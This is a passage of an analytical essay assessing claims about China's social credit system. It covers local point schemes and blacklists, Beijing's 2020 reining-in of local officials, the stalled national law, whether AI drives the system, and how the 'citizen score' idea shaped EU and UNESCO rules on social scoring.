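Evidence from other cities mostly supports him. According to MERICS, city schemes had come to resemble airline loyalty programmes, in that people joined voluntarily and could lose only minor perks. About 5% of residents in Xiamen, 15% in Hangzhou and 1.5% in Wuhu had activated their accounts, and fewer used them regularly. Officials in Weihai decided not to count jaywalking or running red lights. Suzhou planned to work with gaming platforms and mark down people who played video games, but never carried out the plan.

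MERICS also found that the pilots that tried to steer behaviour "beyond what is legally required" had ended or become voluntary. This supports Daum's view of the point schemes as minor, but counts against his claim that they stayed within the law.

In Meritown, the consequences were more serious. People at level AAA got discounts on their heating bills, while those at level D faced police monitoring. Public servants had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn them only by volunteering. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and could earn only 6% of the rewards, while urban residents faced 12% of the penalties and could earn 48% of the rewards. Someone who lost 50 points for abusing a family member could regain them with 300 hours of volunteer work.

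The drunk-driving comparison also doesn't apply to the rules that went beyond the law. A drunk driver loses points on top of a criminal sentence, so the points look trivial by comparison. The effect of losing points and dropping a level may still be small for a petitioner, but a petitioner has committed no crime and would otherwise not be punished at all.

The blacklists also sometimes went too far. MERICS agrees with Daum that social credit creates no new substantial obligations, and found that only about 0.5% of the population of 28 model cities was on a blacklist, mostly for defying court judgments. But it also describes cities that blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Anqing, one of the 28, blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance taking away someone with suspected Covid-19. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took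 their children out of school to protest against compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Ningbo's environmental rules let the authorities list any violation that the environmental department "believes" should be listed.

### Beijing reins in local officials

The central government had come to a similar conclusion by late 2020. In November the State Council devoted much of a weekly meeting to the problem. According to the official summary, translated in Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* (2020), agencies had to rely strictly on laws and regulations when treating conduct as credit information, and they needed a legally binding document before they could call anyone untrustworthy. Penalties had to fit the breach. Officials could no longer order banks, trade associations or the news media to punish people, and they had to review their existing measures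 and correct any that did not comply.

The state news agency Xinhua reported at the time that some places and sectors had tended to expand their records, blacklists and joint punishments arbitrarily. In December, the State Council issued formal guidance. According to Yang, the council was responding to reports that local governments were punishing people for trivial things such as jaywalking and sorting their rubbish incorrectly, and it told them to punish only conduct that was already illegal. Lian Weiliang, a senior official at the state planning agency, told a press conference that month that local governments had turned to credit measures when they found a problem hard to regulate, and he called these measures "incompatible with the rule of law". Rongcheng later dropped some of its disputed criteria and let residents opt out.

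These orders are the strongest evidence about how accurate Daum was. They confirm his view that the central government wanted the system to enforce its laws, not to let every city invent offences. But he was wrong to assume that local officials had kept to that design. If local schemes had punished only breaches of law, the State Council would not have needed to tell them to start doing so. His 2021 article, written after the clean-up began, describes the system more accurately than his 2019 essay.

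The clean-up did not reach everywhere at once. Liu and Rona-Tas were still doing fieldwork in Meritown in 2022. At the end of that year, Trauth-Goik and Sel reported that participation in local schemes was voluntary in most districts, except for people in certain jobs, such as government employees.

"A legal basis" is also a looser requirement in China than it may sound. Pekingnology interpreted the State Council's wording as ruling out orders from ministries and local governments but still allowing regulations passed by local people's congresses. Larger cities can pass these regulations with provincial approval, which Chaoyang received in July for its 2026 regulation. A county-level city like Meritown cannot, but a larger city that wants to penalise something new can first pass a regulation that makes it a breach of law.

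The data directory also has the same exception as the catalogue of penalties. The NDRC and People's Bank of China explained that, under the 2025 edition, agencies may record information outside the directory if a law, a regulation or a central policy document provides for it. The directory therefore limits a mayor, but it limits the national leadership much less, because the leadership can add a category by issuing a policy document. The 13 permitted categories include compliance with laws and the performance of contracts, but also honours for honesty and the results of "credit evaluations".

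### A law that has not arrived

A national law could have settled some of these questions, and the government published a draft on 14 November 2022. Daum told Yang that the draft "doesn't reflect a major sea change at all", though many foreign readers took it for the start of the system they had been expecting. The draft mostly repeated local rules already in force in cities such as Shanghai, and he thought it did not add "a whole lot of value".

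Trauth-Goik and Sel agreed that the draft was largely a compilation, but were more worried by its wording. Article 2 defined untrustworthiness as conduct that state bodies had lawfully confirmed as "not complying with integrity", but the draft never defined integrity, although nearly half of its articles used the word. Article 91 would have allowed other organisations and individuals to impose their own restrictions on people with relatively poor credit. Both provisions would have weakened the principle that only a breach of law leads to a penalty, the first by leaving the offence undefined and the second by allowing private parties to impose penalties.

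The draft has not become law. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. The national legislature's plan for 2026, as amended in April, does not include the social credit law among its bills for further review, bills for a first reading or preparatory projects. As of December 2026, China appears likely to end the year without a social credit law.

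The government has continued to tighten the system through policy documents instead. In March 2025, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for a single set of rules covering every kind of organisation and person, with rewards and punishments that are "reasonable and lawful". They also told governments to record their own broken promises, such as those in procurement and investment deals, and to limit offending agencies' access to public funds.

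The market regulator's blacklist rules have moved closer to what Daum described. According to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), the revised rules, in force since 15 July 2026, provide for listing after an enforcement agency has imposed a relatively severe administrative penalty. A separate decision therefore comes before the blacklisting. The rules do not apply to the courts, so they would not have covered Li Xiaolin's case.

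The two national directories, by contrast, are valid for only two years. New editions replaced the 2025 ones in spring 2026, as GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported, and kept the totals of 13 kinds of data and 14 kinds of penalty. Until the legislature acts, the main national limits on what social credit can record and punish are lists that the planning agency and its partners write themselves and will have to renew in 2028.

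## Whether social credit is an AI surveillance system

In a speech at Harvard in February 2020, Samantha Power, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, said that China was building its social credit system with artificial intelligence. She said the AI would process every citizen's movements, purchases, social media posts and religion, as well as the records of their relatives and friends, to produce a score that the government would keep updating. The score could determine who got a job or social services, who could travel, and whom the police picked up for "preemptive questioning".

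Power's version went further than Pence's 2018 speech by naming a technology and listing the data, which also makes it easier to check. Creemers (2020), in *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, quoted the passage and called the story "largely wrong". Creemers teaches Chinese law at Leiden University and edits the site that published the planning outline in English. He wrote that social credit involved no AI, took no data from private companies, did not rate people by what their friends or relatives did, and gave individuals no score at the national level.

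### What the records contain and how officials use them

The central database is the National Credit Information Sharing Platform. Creemers describes a 2016 catalogue of about 400 categories of information for it, some 80% of which concern businesses. The categories can be very detailed, and the culture ministry supplies records of overdue library books. But the information comes from government bodies and leaves out openly political details such as Communist Party membership. The nearest thing to a national rating, which the government introduced in 2019, covers companies. It sorted 33 million enterprises into four classes, from excellent to poor, and local governments give those in the lowest class extra scrutiny.

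The technology was also much cruder than Power suggested. MERICS called social credit the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Officials in the 28 model cities often relied on Excel sheets and the WeChat app, and some cities published their data as news items or images. For various industry blacklists, only 10% to 25% of records reached the central databases. The authorities reported collecting 50 billion pieces of information nationwide, but MERICS found that even the model cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident, which is too little for any algorithm to work out much about a person's life.

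Creemers overstates how separate the system is from private data and surveillance technology. Cheung and Chen (2021), in *From Datafication to Data State*, report that the state planning agency, the NDRC, had agreements with several companies to add their clients' credit data to the national database. Some model cities also explored working with technology firms to calculate how likely a business was to break trust. Creemers himself mentions that Shenzhen used facial recognition cameras to catch jaywalkers and punished them after five offences. These cases don't amount to Power's system, but they show that AI and private data played a peripheral role in social credit.

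Cheung and Chen also call joint punishment "semi-automated". When one agency blacklists someone, the national platform matches the name against other agencies' records, and those agencies can impose their own penalties without reinvestigating. Under one agreement between ministries, for example, customs denies trusted-trader status to people who lied about being related to their spouse when they registered their marriage, without considering whether the lie has anything to do with trade.

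This is compatible with what MERICS found, because the two studies describe different stages. People decide whom to blacklist, and computers then help spread the consequences. The second stage needs only identity numbers and a shared database, not machine learning. A traveller whose identity card the booking system rejects may still find the decision as hard to contest as one made by an AI.

Creemers and MERICS wrote between 2020 and 2022, and AI has become far more capable since then, so their findings do not establish how agencies process credit records in 2026. The market regulator's 2026 blacklist rules still require a human decision before a listing, but they do not specify what software agencies use to choose whom to inspect, which is where AI would probably be most useful. MERICS had already noted that large Chinese technology companies were winning contracts to build credit data platforms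 and were keen to sell AI-aided analysis. The evidence strongly supports Daum's observation that the plans contained little automation, but only for the years when he was describing them.

### The exchange with Reijers

In 2019, the year before Power's speech, Daum disputed what should count as a social credit system. Liav Orgad and Wessel Reijers organised an online debate at the European University Institute on whether China's system was leading the way to a dystopian future. Reijers opened it with an essay, "How to Make 'the Perfect' Citizen?", in *The Chinese Social Credit System*. According to the summary in *A dystopian future?* (Orgad and Reijers 2019), which collects the debate, Reijers answered yes and warned of dictatorial tendencies, while Jens van 't Klooster answered no and saw social credit as a promising way to distribute goods more justly than prices do.

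Reijers defined a social credit system by three features: it tracks people, scores them, and uses rewards and punishments to turn good conduct into a kind of game. He added that such systems, unlike ordinary ratings, take in many kinds of everyday behaviour and score the person as a whole. Daum replied that these criteria were "neither closely derived from Chinese law nor reflective of its practice". He doubted that China's social credit system would meet them.

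This reply does not refute the definition, because it makes sense to describe a dangerous kind of system before anyone has built one. The warning can also rest on evidence from other countries, which Daum's writing on Chinese blacklists does not contradict. Dumbrava (2019), in *The Citizen, the Tyrant, and the Tyranny of Patterns*, sided with Reijers by citing government agencies around the world that were adopting scoring systems and predictive algorithms from banking and marketing.

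Reijers was answering a question about China, however, so his answer depends on whether China's system fits his criteria. Most of the national system does not, because a blacklist records a specific violation and gives no overall score. Some local schemes fit well, and Meritown's meets nearly all the criteria without needing AI.

Daum knew of such schemes but set them aside because he believed, wrongly in Meritown's case, that they deducted points only for breaking the law. His objection is stronger when applied to the name, because if "social credit system" means any scheme that scores a whole person, readers will assume the Chinese programme of that name does too.

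### Police surveillance and Xinjiang

Daum accepts that China watches its people closely, but he objects to calling all of this surveillance social credit. He told China Law & Policy that the police have their own systems, including street cameras and the ability to get into computers and networks. In his reply to Reijers, he wrote that China has no independent courts or free media to restrain the police, so it will put up less resistance to wrongful arrests based on facial recognition errors or to opaque algorithms that profile potential criminals. He thought reports from Xinjiang already confirmed these fears.

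Creemers distinguishes surveillance, which gathers new information about people, from social credit, which combines information the government already has. The main surveillance programmes are also older. In 2000, the police ministry announced Golden Shield, which monitors online activity and gives officers easier access to camera footage. Skynet, a plan to cover the cities with cameras, followed in 2005. Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, was meant to extend video coverage to all "key public areas" by 2020, especially in the countryside. Creemers cites an estimate of 500 million cameras, or one for every 2.8 citizens.

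MERICS adds the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang to this list and says that such projects often operate covertly and outside the law. The authorities were testing AI and big data analysis mainly in urban policing. Power's description of a state that follows people's movements and questions them before they have done anything therefore fits the police systems much better than it fits social credit.

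Writers often group social credit with AI surveillance. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, lists cameras with facial recognition, software that identifies voices on phone calls, and mass DNA collection, then adds a nationwide social credit system "intended to assess the conduct of every Chinese citizen". The first three are surveillance technologies, so a reader would naturally assume that social credit is one too. The institutions behind social credit and surveillance do partly overlap. The NDRC, which leads the work on social credit, also launched Sharp Eyes with eight other agencies, so it has had a role on both sides of the division that Daum and Creemers describe.

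Xinjiang is Daum's main example of what the state does when it wants control quickly. He told China Law & Policy that the mass detentions there had little to do with social credit and that their legal basis was "shaky at best". He argued that a government that can lock up large numbers of people does not need to invent a scoring system to control them. This is a good reason to doubt that social credit is the state's chief instrument of repression, but a weaker reason to think that the state would not want a subtler one. Mass detention is expensive and conspicuous, and the authorities used it against particular ethnic groups in one region. Records and small penalties could influence hundreds of millions of people whom no government would want to detain.

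In 2022 Daum told The China Project that the story of Xinjiang is fundamentally about ethnic hatred and discrimination, which predate the technology. He suggested that reporters emphasise the technology because it makes Xinjiang stand out among many crises and makes the subject easier to relate to, since people everywhere worry about being monitored, while genocide seems like something that happens to others.

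For the same reason, Daum dislikes the word "techno-authoritarianism", which he thinks merges two worries. One is that authoritarian governments use new technology, which he considers well worth studying. The other is that technology can itself become tyrannical, whoever runs it, by controlling what people see and conditioning how they behave. He thinks forced assimilation in Xinjiang would continue without the technology, and that the second worry applies to democracies too. The distinction helps in deciding what to oppose, since better rules on algorithms would not end a policy of assimilation, but it matters less to someone the police have detained because of what a camera recorded.

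Daum also worries about how the myth affects other countries. He wrote in 2019 that if people believe everyone in China lives under an all-seeing algorithm, "anything less invasive" begins to look acceptable. They may then overlook how comfortable a system of control can be, and how much companies in their own countries already know about them.

### The data state

Cheung and Chen accept that social credit is fragmented and that its measures vary from place to place, but they draw a darker conclusion than Daum. They argue that social credit could turn China into a "data state" if its functions merged and it connected fully to the government's other data projects. They define a data state as one that uses data to monitor, evaluate and control people comprehensively, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. They do not say that China had become one by 2021.

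The functions Cheung and Chen have in mind closely match the three parts that Daum called "very siloed", so they disagree with him about how long the parts will stay separate. They think the official idea of "credit" pulls the parts together. Someone may repay every loan but break environmental rules, or be honest with friends but refuse to obey a court. Those facts matter to different people for different reasons, yet the word "untrustworthy" can cover all of them and hides why the person acted that way. In Cheung and Chen's terms, the "data self", a profile that the state compiles, begins to determine how officials treat the living person, or "bio-self".

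They give examples of the parts already being connected. A city in Shandong linked social credit to a smartphone app for ideological study. Residents who read the assigned material and did well in its quizzes could exchange their points for cheaper loans from local banks, and the app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020. The scheme connected political education with finance, two parts that Daum treats as separate. In some cities, the platform also automatically sends residents' credit records to the agencies that run "grid management", in which local staff each watch over a small block of a neighbourhood. Some richer provinces planned to use the combined data to predict threats to social stability.

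Much of Cheung and Chen's other evidence concerns Chinese digital life in general, such as mobile payments and facial recognition on the subway. It shows that the state could learn a lot about people, but not that social credit officials receive the data. MERICS's findings about missing records and incompatible lists also suggest that the merger was a long way off. The argument is still a serious answer to Daum because it requires only shared records and a vague idea of trust, both of which exist, rather than a citizen score or AI.

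Creemers, who agrees with Daum on most points, gave a similar warning in 2020. He welcomed the central government's plan to stop local officials from punishing lawful conduct, but it would also centralise the system. Together with the growth of surveillance during the pandemic, he wrote, this would increase the state's capacity for "pervasive and intrusive social control". Incompatible databases lead to inconsistent treatment, but they also make it harder to track a person across the whole country.

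His example of where this might lead was the health code. Ant Group and Tencent began developing these phone apps in February 2020 under the State Council's direction. The apps combined users' answers about symptoms and travel with government data to assign each person a green, yellow or red code. Yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant 14. Users complained that they could not find out how the app had calculated their code or appeal the result. Creemers also cites a New York Times report that the Alipay version sent the user's location to an outside server at every scan, through a function whose name referred to the police. The codes had no link to social credit, but they used algorithms and live tracking to restrict what people could do, much as social credit does in the myth.

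Even so, Creemers thought there was little risk that social credit would become an AI engine of repression, because the Communist Party would never hand its officials' decisions to a machine. This is hard to accept, because the state had just let health code software decide who could leave home, for millions of people. Officials can also keep the final decision and still follow a computer's recommendation nearly every time.

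### Social scoring in AI policy

By then lawmakers had also taken up the idea of a citizen score, which they call "social scoring". The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban took effect in February 2025 and covers companies as well as governments. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had covered only public authorities and referred to people's "trustworthiness", a word central to Chinese social credit.

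In 2022 Daum agreed with an interviewer that bans on citizen scoring were a response to popular reports about China, although he expected the documents to avoid naming it. He was right about Europe. The EU's AI Act does not mention China, but Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, writes that China "explicitly inspired" the ban. Genicot also describes the 2014 plan as a project to rate every Chinese citizen's good behaviour with digital technologies and AI, so the misreading persisted in European scholarship. Daum had also heard that everyone involved was certain about banning citizen scores and autonomous weapons, but this was wrong about weapons, because the Act excludes military systems.

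The European ban comes close to describing joint punishment, a real Chinese practice that imposes penalties in fields unrelated to the original offence. Although lawmakers had a mythical score in mind, they fairly described what is wrong with this practice. The ban would probably not cover these penalties, mainly because officials, rather than an AI system, make the judgment.

Genicot's account also partly supports Daum's fear of complacency. European banks, employers and public bodies already score people to assess their creditworthiness, measure their productivity, or detect benefit fraud and terrorist risks, and the Act does not aim to prohibit such scoring. Lawmakers could condemn the Chinese example and leave familiar practices alone. But the myth also worked against complacency by helping to produce a law that restricts governments and companies in Europe. Daum conceded something like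 this in 2022, when he said that Europeans had misunderstood China's system but that looking at it had still made them think about what they did not want algorithms to do.

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says that governments and others should not use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. Daum said China's participation amazed people who thought the text was directed at China. In his view, the Chinese government saw no conflict because it does not run a citizen score.

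That explanation works for the national system, and even the local point schemes relied mostly on people rather than AI. It does not work for the sentence's rule against mass surveillance. China's camera networks and the police platforms in Xinjiang are much harder to reconcile with that rule than social credit is with the rule against scoring. The recommendation is not binding, so China gave up little by joining it.

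### Why the score story lasted

By 2022 Daum had given up hope of dispelling the myth. When he explained what the social credit system was, people would ask whether he meant that it wasn't real, because they already took the phrase to mean a citizen score.

Daum thought people were already anxious that technology would sort them into a "digital caste system". Television had shown them what that might look like, in *Black Mirror* and in *The Good Place*, a comedy in which a running total of points decides who goes to heaven. When they heard the words "social credit", they attached them to this fear. This would explain why the story spread among people with no particular interest in China, and why facts about Chinese regulation did so little to stop it.

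Daum acknowledged that Sesame Credit's boasts contributed to the fear, as did point schemes in Chinese cities as large as Shanghai. A reader who came across one of the harsher schemes could reasonably think the debunkers were wrong.

Eventually the story spread back to China. Daum noticed a large increase in Chinese posts telling people they were about to lose social credit points. The people writing them knew the system didn't work that way and had taken up the foreign myth as a joke.
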